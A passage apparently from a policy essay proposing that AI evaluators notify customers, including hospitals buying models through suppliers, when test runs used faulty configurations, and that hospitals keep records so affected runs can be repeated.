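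The contract would then require the evaluator to notify every customer whose runs used a seriously faulty configuration, whoever discovered the fault. The notice should identify the affected runs, the failed control, any outside network activity and what the evaluator still doesn't know. Customers could also ask the evaluator to check whether their past runs used the faulty configuration. Without good records, that check could require a long investigation, and some logs might no longer exist.

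This proposal should add little work for an evaluator that already keeps good records, and it doesn't require the evaluator to reveal other customers' confidential information. But it is written for organisations that buy tests directly. A hospital usually buys a model or an agent, and the developer contracts with the evaluator for the tests. The hospital would therefore need its supplier to pass on any notice that affects a result in the system card. A small hospital may have too little power to insist on this, but a group of hospitals or a national purchasing body might have enough.

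The hospital should keep the same kind of record for its own tests. If its contractor later discovers that the copied patient system had the wrong permission settings for a week, the hospital can repeat that week's runs instead of the whole trial.
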